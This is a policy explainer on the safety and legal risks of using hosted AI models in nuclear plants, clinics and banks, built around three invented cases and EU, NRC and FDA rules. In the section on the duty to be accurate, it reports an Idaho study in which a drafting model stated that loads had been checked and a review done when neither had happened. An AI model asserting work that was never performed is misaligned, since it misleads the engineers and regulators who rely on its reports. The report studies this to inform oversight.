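# Deploying hosted frontier AI models in nuclear, medical and financial systems: safety and compliance risks

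## What a hosted model is and who answers for its use

A hosted frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day, running on computers that belong to its developer or to a cloud company. Customers reach it over a network and pay for the amount of text they send and receive. Hospitals, banks and nuclear plant operators rarely build such models. They rent them, often through a company that sells a product for their sector, such as clinical documentation or fraud operations, built on another company's model. As a result, the organisation that must answer for an error often cannot find out for itself why the error happened.

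The provider develops the model or serves it to customers. A cloud company may run the model on the provider's behalf. The integrator builds a sector product on top of the model and sells it. The deployer is the regulated organisation that uses the product in its work, such as a plant operator, hospital or bank. One company can fill several of these roles; for example, a large bank that writes its own software is both integrator and deployer.

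### How a request travels

When a doctor types a ten-word question about a patient's medication history, the integrator's software adds extracts from the patient's record, the earlier conversation, a list of functions the model may call, and standing instructions that the doctor never sees. Engineers call the combined text the prompt. The model retains nothing between requests, so the prompt must include all the information needed for the answer and can easily reach twenty thousand words.

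The hospital can see the question and the answer, but it can see the prompt only if the integrator allows it, and some integrators treat their instructions as trade secrets. This matters because the search step may fail to fetch the page that records an allergy. The model will then write a fluent answer that omits the allergy, and no test of the model alone would have exposed the fault.

The software then sends the prompt, encrypted, to the provider or the cloud company. That service checks the customer's account, applies usage limits and picks a machine in some data centre. A deployer can often choose the region by contract. It cannot choose the machine, and it sees the service's internal logs only as far as the contract allows. (How long anyone keeps the prompt is a contract question too.)

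The provider's safeguards screen text for signs of misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or hacking, before or while the model works. They can block a request or cut an answer short. Legitimate questions can resemble misuse, as when a toxicologist asks about lethal doses or a nuclear engineer asks about fuel damage. The provider sets the screening thresholds, seldom publishes them in detail, and can change them without asking the deployer.

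The model consists of weights, an enormous set of numbers adjusted during training. The service uses them to calculate probabilities for the next fragment of text from the text so far, picks a fragment, adds it to the end and repeats until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves chance, which is one reason the same prompt can produce different answers. The deployer never holds the weights and does not know in any detail what the provider trained the model on. It therefore cannot tell whether its own test questions were in the training data, or whether an answer about drug interactions draws more on a pharmacology textbook or an internet forum. A provider can also update the model without changing the name that appears in the contract.

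The model returns either prose or a structured request, for instance to search the maintenance records for a valve or to place a hold on a payment. It cannot carry out the request itself. The integrator's software reads the request, checks whether its rules permit the action, carries it out if they do, and returns the result to the model in a new prompt. An agent is this loop repeated many times, with or without a person involved between steps. The deployer can therefore keep permissions, spending limits and a record of every action in ordinary software on its own side of the network.

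### The difference from certified software

Safety regulators already know how to approve software. Developers build the program in an infusion pump or a reactor shutdown system from written requirements. They trace each part of the code to a requirement and each requirement to a test. An assessor can read all of the code, and the approved version stays in place until someone formally changes it. Engineers who find a fault can usually reproduce it.

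That account makes the older arrangement look slightly better than it was. Hospitals and banks have long run products whose code they have never read, and plenty of ordinary software now runs on a vendor's servers and changes every week. But someone competent had inspected the safety-critical software, and the installed version was the one they had inspected.

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, has a category for "software of unknown provenance". A manufacturer that uses such a component must specify what it needs from the component, record the exact version, and review the supplier's published list of known faults. Hosted models fit these requirements poorly. If the provider can change the version without changing the model's name, the manufacturer's record may not identify the model in use. The faults a provider can publish for a language model are also mostly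 tendencies, such as sometimes producing references that do not exist, rather than defects that engineers can fix one by one.

A hospital that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines gets a fixed version and complete logs, but it still has no specification. Even the developer has no document that states what the model will do for each kind of input, and can't trace a wrong dose to the line of code that caused it. Contracts and private hosting can give a deployer back some control over changes, but they don't supply the missing specification, so a vendor who presents private hosting as the answer to both problems is overselling it. The only remedies on offer for the missing specification are testing and limits on what the model may do.

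### Three cases

Three invented cases will serve as examples throughout.

In Case A, an engineer at a nuclear plant wants to replace an obsolete relay with a digital one and must first determine whether the change needs the regulator's approval. An AI assistant searches the plant's design records and drafts the document that answers this question, called a screening. The relay isn't replaced until people have signed the screening. The danger is that the draft is well written but misses one paragraph of the safety analysis, and the plant makes the change without the approval it needed.

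Case B is a clinic where the tool listens to a visit, writes the note and proposes medication orders, which a doctor accepts or rejects. An error can reach a patient within the hour. It can also affect later visits, because the next doctor will read the note as fact.

In case C, a bank's agent investigates suspicious payments. It collects account histories, compares them with known fraud patterns, and then holds or releases the money itself. Holding or releasing a payment is a "consequential action", which in the rest of this report means an act with real effects that are difficult or impossible to undo. A wrongly released payment may be impossible to recover, and a customer whose payment is wrongly held may lose a house purchase.

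### Why the duty stays with the deployer

Most sector law regulates the activity and leaves the choice of tools to whoever performs it. The plant operator holds the licence, the hospital and its clinicians owe care to the patient, and the bank must treat its customers lawfully and control its risks. Using a hosted model does not transfer these duties to the model's provider. A contract can make the provider or integrator pay for some of the loss, but the regulator will still hold the deployer responsible. The main exception is where the law regulates the product itself. A company that sells a medical device takes on a manufacturer's duties, while the hospital keeps its own.

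There is a decent argument for this arrangement. The provider serves millions of users and cannot know that one of them is screening relay replacements, while the deployer chose the use, knows the setting and can decide against it. But the deployer lacks much of the information it would need to do the job well. *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* (McKenzie, 2026), an opinion piece for bankers, describes banks as becoming accountable for decision-making systems that they did not design and cannot really inspect. It advises banks to put hard questions to vendors, which is sensible but works better for a bank with bargaining power than for a rural clinic.

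### The EU AI Act

The main law that applies across the sectors is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Under the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. It therefore covers an American model inside a Dutch hospital's software.

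The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and one of the two ways a system can enter that class is through product law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before sale. Medical devices are among these products. *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l'intelligenza artificiale* (Manis, 2026) explains that whether EU device law applies depends entirely on the purpose the manufacturer declares. Software that only types up a visit generally has no medical purpose, but software that proposes a drug for a particular patient does. Device law generally requires outside certification for software that informs treatment decisions, so Case B is a single product with one high-risk half.

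An AI system can also be classed as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes judging whether a person is creditworthy, sorting emergency patients by urgency, and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, but not lending to companies. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 tie the credit entry to essential services. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), bank accounts and mortgages count as essential, while stock trading and premium credit cards do not. A listed system can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people, as credit scoring does.

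Case C probably falls outside the Act's high-risk category, because the credit entry expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The only case in which a model moves money without a person's approval therefore gets the lightest treatment. That is odd if one cares about autonomy, but the Act classifies systems mainly by purpose.

Case A is harder to classify. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of electricity, and a 2026 amendment excludes tools for mere user assistance or efficiency. A drafting assistant seems to fit that exclusion. But the amendment's next paragraph still counts any system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component, whatever the vendor calls it. Because engineers check every draft, the operator has the better argument that the assistant is not a safety component, though this is far from certain. The European Commission's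 *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) will not settle the question, because they are explicitly non-binding and leave final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

| Use | High-risk under the Act? | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device software that needs outside certification | Yes, through product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Emergency patient triage; eligibility for public healthcare | Yes, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
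| Judging a person's creditworthiness for a mortgage or bank account | Yes, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component in electricity supply | Yes, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Typing up visit notes, with no medical purpose | Generally no | None |
| Detecting payment fraud | Generally no | None |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, set these dates. The original ones were August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the law's text. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) give the legislators' reasons for the delay, which were that the technical standards were late and so were the national bodies meant to oversee and assess compliance. The law firm Steptoe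 points out that the Act's transparency duties still generally apply from 2 August 2026, and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

Under a further concession, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This concession is less secure for a tool built on a hosted model, because the provider may replace the model. If the provider did this to a credit tool in 2028, the amended text does not specify whether that would count as a significant change to the tool's design, so a bank relying on the concession could not be sure it still applied.

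Once the duties apply, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The logging duty sensibly covers only logs under the deployer's control, but much of the record may be held elsewhere.

In the Act, unlike in this report, "provider" means whoever puts the AI system on the market or into service under its own name, which in case B would usually be the integrator. A deployer can also become a provider. A bank that uses a general-purpose chatbot to judge mortgage applicants, for example, takes on the provider's duties. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to become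 a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service could therefore leave the bank with all of the provider's duties but without the documentation. An integrator that openly builds a high-risk product is better off, because the Act requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier commits to providing the necessary information and access.

The rules for medical devices may change again. In September 2026, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned that a pending reform of device law could take these products out of the AI Act. The association's members sell testing and certification, so they have an interest in the outcome, but the reform is in fact being negotiated. Manis, writing in November, still treats both device law and the AI Act as applying.

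### Why US agencies write "super intelligence"

Anyone who reads recent American rules on these subjects will see ordinary AI called "super intelligence", or SI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to use the new term in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the official reason, which is that the old name understates what the technology can now do.

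The order to call AI "super intelligence" (SI) did not change the legal definition. SI covers whatever counted as artificial intelligence under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A simple fraud-scoring program can meet that definition. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that existing rules, contracts and grants keep their wording, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

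The choice of words is unfortunate because "superintelligence" was already a technical term, as Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'* before the order. Researchers and AI companies use it for a hypothetical intellect far beyond the human one, and Senator Bernie Sanders's call to ban superintelligence uses it in the same sense. On its *Super Intelligence* (2026) page, however, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses "SI-enabled plant monitoring systems" to mean AI software in plants, and it tells readers to treat the two terms as the same unless a page indicates otherwise.

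Giella found that several federal departments use both terms on their websites, and California has ordered its agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". A compliance officer looking for the American rules should search for both terms.

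## Finding what nuclear regulation requires

Language models are already common in American nuclear plants, where staff use them to find and draft documents. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* article reporting that vendors offered AI to nearly all of the country's 94 reactors in 2026, and that most accepted. The article adds that the tools' output goes to people and that the tools play no part in operating the plant.

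The NRC has no separate rules for AI tools. The operator in Case A, where an assistant drafts the screening for a relay replacement, has to apply general rules written for people, paper and conventional software.

### What the plants use

The product with the widest reach is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the Californian start-up Atomic Canyon launched in August 2026. *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (World Nuclear News, 2026) describes a Knowledge Assistant, which uses NRC guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, and an Operating Experience Assistant, which searches accounts of past events by meaning as well as by keyword. The industry piloted both for six months, and early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors.

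Two industry bodies run the project. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sponsors it and the Electric Power Research Institute manages it, according to *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of slides for an NRC symposium. Austin warns on the first slide that every screenshot shows unverified output, which is also what any such tool produces.

Atomic Canyon also planned to pilot a troubleshooting assistant before the end of 2026. Nuclear Engineering International expects it to guide plant staff step by step through equipment problems and suggest likely points of failure. Engineers would still check the advice and do the work, but the assistant would be helping to diagnose faults, not just looking up documents.

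NIVA grew out of a narrower system at Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear plant. The plant's operator, Pacific Gas and Electric, announced that earlier system in November 2024. Tech Brew's *California nuclear power plant taps generative AI in industry first* (2024) described its work as office tasks such as document search. The plant has more than two billion pages to search, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The American Nuclear Society's *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* says the aim was to cut searches from hours to seconds.

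Diablo Canyon's system runs on the plant's own machines, to keep its data isolated. The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reported the delivery of eight NVIDIA H100 processors for the purpose. Atomic Canyon's rival Nuclearn also sells systems that run on the customer's premises, according to its vendor profile on the software review site G2. Oxford (2025), in *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations*, reported that Nuclearn had built its own 32-billion-parameter language model. (Parameters are a model's weights.)

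It is less clear which model writes NIVA's answers or where that model runs. NIVA's retrieval engine, FERMI, is a family of small open models. Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025) tested a FERMI model with 110 million parameters in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, an Idaho National Laboratory report. They class it as an embedding model, which finds relevant passages but cannot hold a conversation, so another model must write the answers. World Nuclear News and Nuclear Engineering International don't identify that model or its location in their reports on the launch, and neither does Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*. A plant that wants to use NIVA should get the model's name and location in writing.

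Judging by what vendors disclose, operating plants do not usually use hosted frontier models like the one in Case A. Hosted models are still attractive for their capability. Mapes and colleagues observe that cloud models are usually more sophisticated than local ones, and they got their best results from a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and from other OpenAI models.

### Grading the work

The operator's first job in Case A is to find out what the relay does. American rules class equipment as safety-related if, during and after the accidents the plant was designed to withstand, the plant relies on it to keep the reactor coolant system intact, shut the reactor down safely, or prevent or limit a release of radiation. A relay that starts an emergency diesel generator is therefore safety-related, while one in the car park lighting is not.

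Nuclear regulators apply a graded approach, in which controls are stricter where failure would have worse consequences. British site licences, for example, require operators to classify modifications by their safety significance. An AI assistant has no obvious grade, because the same tool may draft both a screening and a routine staff notice. It makes sense to grade each use by the decision the draft will inform.

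Suppose the relay does start a diesel generator, and the plant has two diesels, each with its own relay. The safety analysis assumes that at least one diesel will start if the plant loses outside power.

Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR) contains 18 quality assurance criteria for work that affects safety-related equipment. The design control criterion requires someone other than the original designer to check the design. Other criteria cover purchased services, records and the correction of faults. Appendix B doesn't forbid a machine-written draft, but the operator must have competent people take responsibility for the draft and have it checked independently.

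The industry's quality standard, NQA-1, generally lets engineers either verify a design program in advance or check its results each time they use it. Advance verification suits a program that stays the same and does one job. A hosted model may change and accepts any question, so in practice the operator has to check every result. This checking takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

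### The test for changes

The screening falls under 10 CFR 50.59, the rule on changes that an operator may make on its own authority. Mapes and colleagues explain that the operator must assess any proposed change against the rule's criteria and document the result. If the change crosses one of the thresholds, the operator needs a licence amendment, which typically takes far more time and analysis. The NRC may also ask for more information before deciding on the amendment.

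In practice the assessment has two stages. First, an engineer determines whether the change could adversely affect a function described in the plant's safety analysis report. If not, the engineer records the reason and the plant can go ahead. If so, engineers assess the change against eight criteria, including whether it would more than minimally increase the likelihood of a malfunction of important equipment, and whether it could lead to a malfunction with a different result from any considered in the safety analysis. The NRC must approve the change first if it meets any of these criteria or alters the technical specifications, which are the operating limits that form part of the licence.

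Digital relays cause difficulty under this test because two with the same software can fail at the same moment for the same reason, and then neither diesel starts. The old electromechanical relays usually fail separately, through wear or a bad contact. If the safety analysis considered only the loss of one diesel, losing both is a malfunction with a new result, and the plant may need approval for what looks like a straightforward replacement.

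### The duty to be accurate

Under 10 CFR 50.9, the information an operator gives the NRC and the records the rules require it to keep must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The rule makes no exception for software-generated text.

An experiment by Mapes and colleagues shows how a draft can break it. They gave their GPT-4o system sections from other plants' applications and had it write the Farley plant's section on the mechanisms that move the control rods. An expert found the wording mostly acceptable, but the draft gave a coolant temperature of 554.2°F where Farley's real application has 541.1°F. It also reported that updated loads were within the allowable limits, although nobody had calculated them. When the researchers supplied pages from Farley's own documents, the new draft still had the wrong temperature, cited the wrong edition of the engineering code, and again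 described a review that had never taken place.

The invented review is the worse error. A reviewer can check a temperature against the plant's documents, but would have to ask the engineers to confirm a claim that they evaluated something. Such a claim also reads like any other sentence in a licensing document.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far more capable, so the error rates are not a sound estimate for current models. Better models will copy temperatures more reliably, but they still can't determine whether someone in the building did a calculation unless they receive a record of it.

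### The isolation of critical systems

The cyber security rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires operators to protect the digital systems that perform safety, security and emergency functions, along with support systems whose compromise could harm those functions. Plants commonly put the most important systems behind one-way devices that let data out but no signals in. Systems behind these devices can't use a hosted model, because it needs traffic in both directions over an outside network.

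The assistant in Case A therefore works on the ordinary business network with copies of the design records. Some of those copies contain export-controlled or security information, so whether the operator may send them to a provider at all is a separate question. An operator that wanted to give the assistant live plant data would have to start with its NRC-approved cyber security plan.

This isolation is a strong protection against an intruder but not against a false statement in a document, because if an engineer believes the statement, they will act on it and install the relay by hand.

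### How an office error reaches the plant

Another failure in the Idaho tests shows where the problem in Case A could begin. The researchers asked about the "CSS", the containment spray system, which limits pressure in the reactor building after a pipe break. The page with the answer used the full name, and the search software returned irrelevant text. The model then answered from its general knowledge, with no sign that anything was missing. Spelling out the name improved the search, but the software still didn't find the right page among thousands.

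In another test, one of OpenAI's strongest systems in February 2025 gave the right containment pressure for every plant on the list, but then answered incorrectly when the researchers added the unit of measurement to a question.

Suppose the same thing happens with the relay. The safety analysis has a paragraph about the two diesels failing independently, but it refers to the relay by an old part number, so the search misses that paragraph. The assistant drafts a screening that describes the relay correctly, cites six real documents and concludes that the change has no adverse effect. Two engineers each open all six citations, find them accurate and sign. The plant then fits the same digital relay to both diesels.

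Nobody in this case was careless. Nuclear Engineering International presents inline citations as NIVA's safeguard, but they let a reader check only what the draft contains, so they don't reveal a missing paragraph. Because the screening ended in "no", nobody did the comparison with the eight criteria or sent a request to the NRC. An inspector might later select the file as part of a sample, perhaps after the relays had been in service for a year.

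The reviewer can guard against this by searching independently as well as reading the draft. A keyword search for every name and part number the relay has had would be tedious, but it might find the paragraph.

### What regulators have done so far

In June 2023 the NRC began to check whether its rules could accommodate AI. The resulting October 2024 report covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. The NRC describes the framework as generally sufficient, with targeted areas where more guidance may help.

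Nuclear Engineering International gives the detail. The Southwest Research Institute, the NRC's contractor, found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight groups:

- actions that a guide assumes a person will perform
- special computations, where the guidance was generally insufficient for judging AI results
- testing before a plant starts up
- control room conditions if a plant ran autonomously
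- periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, the largest group
- software for safety-related uses, where existing guidance was adequate but may need a supplement
- radiation safety work that only certified professionals may do, even if a language model could write the reports
- training, since operators' jobs may change

Most regulations require an action without specifying who must complete it, and most leave the method of calculation open. The contractor found exceptions for emergency core cooling and fracture toughness, where the regulations require physics-based models.

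"Generally sufficient" means that the rules mostly don't prevent the use of AI. It doesn't mean approval, and the operator still has to show that a particular tool is good enough for a particular job. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quotes an NRC official who called the regulations fairly flexible but said that things get "a little more nuanced" when someone has to verify that an AI system is explainable and interpretable.

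Progress since then has been slow. An NRC working group considered the contractor's six recommendations and discussed nine options for guidance, including an internal desk guide and a full regulatory guide. The agency's annual AI workshop in September 2026 was still offering updates on regulatory considerations, according to the announcement in NRC (2026). The NRC's November 2026 account of its preparations lists research, workshops and partnerships, but no finished AI guide for operators.

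Camacho (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* that the NRC had moved to sunset a large number of regulations, so a compliance officer should check the current text of every section before relying on a summary of it.

International work has produced more principles than instructions. In September 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which sets out principles for developers and operators to consider. The NRC is now working with French and German bodies on how to apply such principles. The NRC's own case study is about software that classifies written event reports for regulators, so it will help with Case A only indirectly.

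*OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an exercise by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency in which regulators, operators and technologists worked through a mock safety submission for an AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. They valued explainability but concluded that it is not enough on its own for uses with serious consequences. They wanted defence in depth, meaning several different barriers, so that no single failure leads to harm. One suggestion was to check the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model.

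The exercise dealt with monitoring, but its conclusion applies well to documents too. An assistant is only one barrier, even when it explains convincingly why the relay has no safety function. The keyword search is another, and it fails for different reasons.

### Can software draft a safety analysis?

In 2026 the US Department of Energy (DOE) announced a test on a much larger document than a screening, which runs to a few pages. The document was a chapter of a licence application for a generic gas-cooled reactor. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that a tool from Everstar wrote 208 pages in about a day, while a team would normally need four to six weeks. An expert who reviewed the result found it consistent with a "Revision 0 document", a first issue that people expect to correct.

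The tool, called Gordian, retrieves passages from source documents and cites them in its draft. Experts wrote instructions for each step that made it rely only on citable material, specified what each section needed and had it check its own work. It also flagged missing and inconsistent information in the sources. The DOE considers this an advantage because such faults can go unnoticed through several rounds of human review.

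However, it had trouble distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. Suppose a component normally runs at up to 300 degrees and must never exceed 350. The 50-degree margin allows for faults, measurement error and slow reactions. If a draft gives 350 as the top of the normal range, it removes that margin, even though the number is real and the citation leads to a real page. The DOE's spokesperson listed this among areas for refinement, which understates the problem, because distinguishing the two is one of the main purposes of a safety analysis.

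In *Fission for Algorithms*, published by the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf object to using AI models to generate licensing documents at all. They argue that licensing is meant to reason about the plant's safety, explore the trade-offs between designs and communicate why the plant is safe, and that the documents are a product of that reasoning. In their view, generating the documents with a model doesn't serve that purpose, and a very small mistake can spread through later work with catastrophic results. They also call the promised savings unsubstantiated, and impossible if licensing is to meet its objective.

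Under the DOE's approach, software would write the draft and experts would spend their time refining and reviewing it, with citations showing the source of each statement.

Much depends on whether anyone has done the reasoning before the software starts. In the DOE's test, experts had already written the safety analyses that went into the tool, which mostly had to rearrange their conclusions into the form the NRC expects. Engineers do that kind of work without much fresh thought about the reactor, so "impossible" is too strong a word for it. In Case A, nobody has yet thought about what a digital relay does to this plant's two diesels, and an engineer would find out by reading the safety analysis. Guerra and Khlaaf's argument therefore applies more strongly to the modest screening in Case A than to the 208-page chapter in the DOE's test.

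The evidence for the savings is weak. The single day includes generating the text, but not the experts' work on the instructions or the time a careful reviewer would need for 208 pages. Nuclear News gives no figure for either, and no count of errors. The favourable verdict comes from one expert, relayed by a spokesperson. The source documents were open and partly preliminary, so the test didn't cover the protected records of a real plant. The DOE plans a pilot with approved safety documents and a tool for recording discrepancies. Publishing those discrepancies would support its case more than producing another fast draft.

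Advocates of automation also doubt that writing is the main expense. In *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) looked at the reactor developer NuScale, which spent over $500 million on its design application and received some 4,000 requests for information. They attribute the cost to the exchange between applicant and regulator, who must keep a shared technical record consistent. They propose that the two organisations' AI agents exchange structured messages, with people still making the safety decisions.

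They estimate that separate AI tools on each side would cut a 42-month review to 21 months, and that a shared protocol would cut it to 15. These projections come from a model and a pilot, but they support the claim that AI can save time. They also matter politically, because a May 2025 executive order set an 18-month maximum for reviews of new reactors. This deadline makes fast drafts attractive and puts pressure on the expert review that is supposed to make them safe.

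An engineer in Case A can still benefit from the assistant by reversing the order of work. The engineer first reads the relevant parts of the safety analysis and lists the relay's functions, then has the assistant look for any the engineer missed. If the search fails, the plant still has a list that a person made from the documents.

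## Finding what medical regulation requires

The NRC leaves the choice of office software to the operator, but American medical law regulates some software directly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates makers of medical devices, and software that recommends treatment usually needs FDA authorization before sale if it counts as a device. If it doesn't, no federal agency checks it before sale, and the hospital may be the first independent party to find out how well it works.

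The tool in Case B writes notes and proposes medication orders, and the law treats these jobs differently.

### When software counts as a device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, AI is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The FDA does not typically regulate AI for administrative work such as scheduling or billing, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank.

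Intended use depends mostly on what the maker claims in its labelling and advertising. A doctor who asks a general-purpose chatbot for a dose is generally not using a medical device, because the provider doesn't sell the chatbot for that purpose. The same model may well be part of a medical device when it is built into a product sold for choosing doses. The risk to the patient could be identical in both cases, so a clinic can't infer from the absence of FDA review that a use is safe.

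Devices fall into three classes by risk. Most software devices are in the middle class and reach the market through a "510(k)", in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route instead.

### The exemption for decision support

Congress took some software out of the device definition in 2016, including certain programs that help clinicians decide. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) set out:

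1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

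A program must meet every criterion to be exempt. The third and fourth criteria limit the exemption to tools for healthcare professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

### What changed in January 2026

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read the third criterion narrowly, so software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts.

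New guidance replaced that version on 6 January 2026. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that names only one option, provided that only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Under this policy, known as enforcement discretion, the software may still legally be a device, and the FDA could change the policy without new legislation. A hospital signing a five-year contract therefore has less security than a statutory exemption would give it.

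There is a good case for the change. Penicillin is the only recommended treatment for syphilis in pregnancy. Under the 2022 reading, a program that named only penicillin risked being classed as a device, and its maker could have reduced that risk by also listing a worse drug.

The objection is that someone must decide when only one option is appropriate. The maker of a conventional program can make that decision for each condition before release, and an outsider can check the list. A language model makes the decision anew in every answer. A single suggestion is also easier to accept without much thought, which is a problem when designing human review.

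The guidance on time-critical use changed less than its new wording suggests. The 2026 version moved it from the third criterion, where the 2022 version had put it, to the fourth, because a doctor in a hurry can't review the basis for a recommendation. Software that tells an emergency team whether to give a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke is a device under both versions.

The FDA revised the guidance without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. They also note that the commissioner presented the revision as promoting AI innovation, although the guidance does not specifically mention AI. The guidance therefore gives integrators little direct help with the hardest question for a language model, what counts as the "basis" for its recommendation.

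### Applying the test to Case B

Writing the note is probably not a device function if the software only documents what the doctor and patient said. Recording the visit doesn't change this, but a tool that analysed the patient's cough for signs of pneumonia would fail the first criterion.

However, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, in a summary of the FDA's concerns, gives the example of a tool that is meant to summarise a consultation but inserts a false diagnosis that nobody discussed. The next doctor could then prescribe for a disease the patient doesn't have. Because the tool's intended use is still clerical, it can escape review even though it can do as much harm as a bad recommendation.

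Proposing an order is a recommendation about treatment, so that part of the tool needs the exemption. In a routine visit, it can probably meet the first three criteria if it works from text, addresses the doctor and shows alternatives where reasonable ones exist. The fourth is harder to meet because the software can display the patient's details and link to the guideline, but it can't show how the model arrived at the drug. The model's written explanation is also generated text and may not describe the calculation that produced the answer.

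Doctors may still be able to judge a proposal without seeing how the model reached it, just as they judge a colleague's advice by the facts and the guideline. It is more serious if the search step misses an allergy, because the displayed basis will then look complete and support the wrong drug. The integrator can reduce this risk by having ordinary software take the allergy list, current medicines and kidney function directly from the record and show them beside every proposal.

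Placing an order is different again. Software that transmits an order the doctor has already approved is doing clerical work. Software that places the order on its own is no longer making a recommendation to a professional, and nobody reviews the basis before the patient is affected, so it falls outside the exemption. (Autonomous prescription renewal belongs in this group.)

| What the tool does | Likely status under current US rules | What could change that |
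|---|---|---|
| Writes up what people said in the visit | Not a device | Adding diagnoses or interpretations of its own by design |
| Proposes an order in a routine visit | Exempt, if the doctor can check the basis | Hiding the sources or leaving out reasonable alternatives |
| Proposes an order in an emergency | Device | Little, while the doctor has no time to check |
| Places an order on its own | Device | Having a doctor approve each order first |

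The clinic should ask the vendor for this analysis in writing, for each function. If the vendor relies on the exemption, the clinic should also ask for the test results, which the FDA has not seen.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA has begun to consider how it might regulate generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content, when it forms part of a medical device. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper sets no requirements. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, and doesn't address whether its ideas fit the FDA's existing legal powers.

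*GenAI*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that more than 500 comments arrived. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the comment process would inform future guidance. On 3 November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) said the agency still planned to develop the policy.

FDA guidance on generative AI-enabled medical devices could take a while. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA published an earlier paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but its main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy by deciding individual applications, and it may do the same for generative AI.

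### Two measures of risk

The paper would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the software acts. It runs from information that doesn't direct anyone, such as a heart-risk score, to information that points to a particular action, then to action under a clinician's supervision, and finally to fully autonomous action. The other axis measures the clinical harm that could result if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

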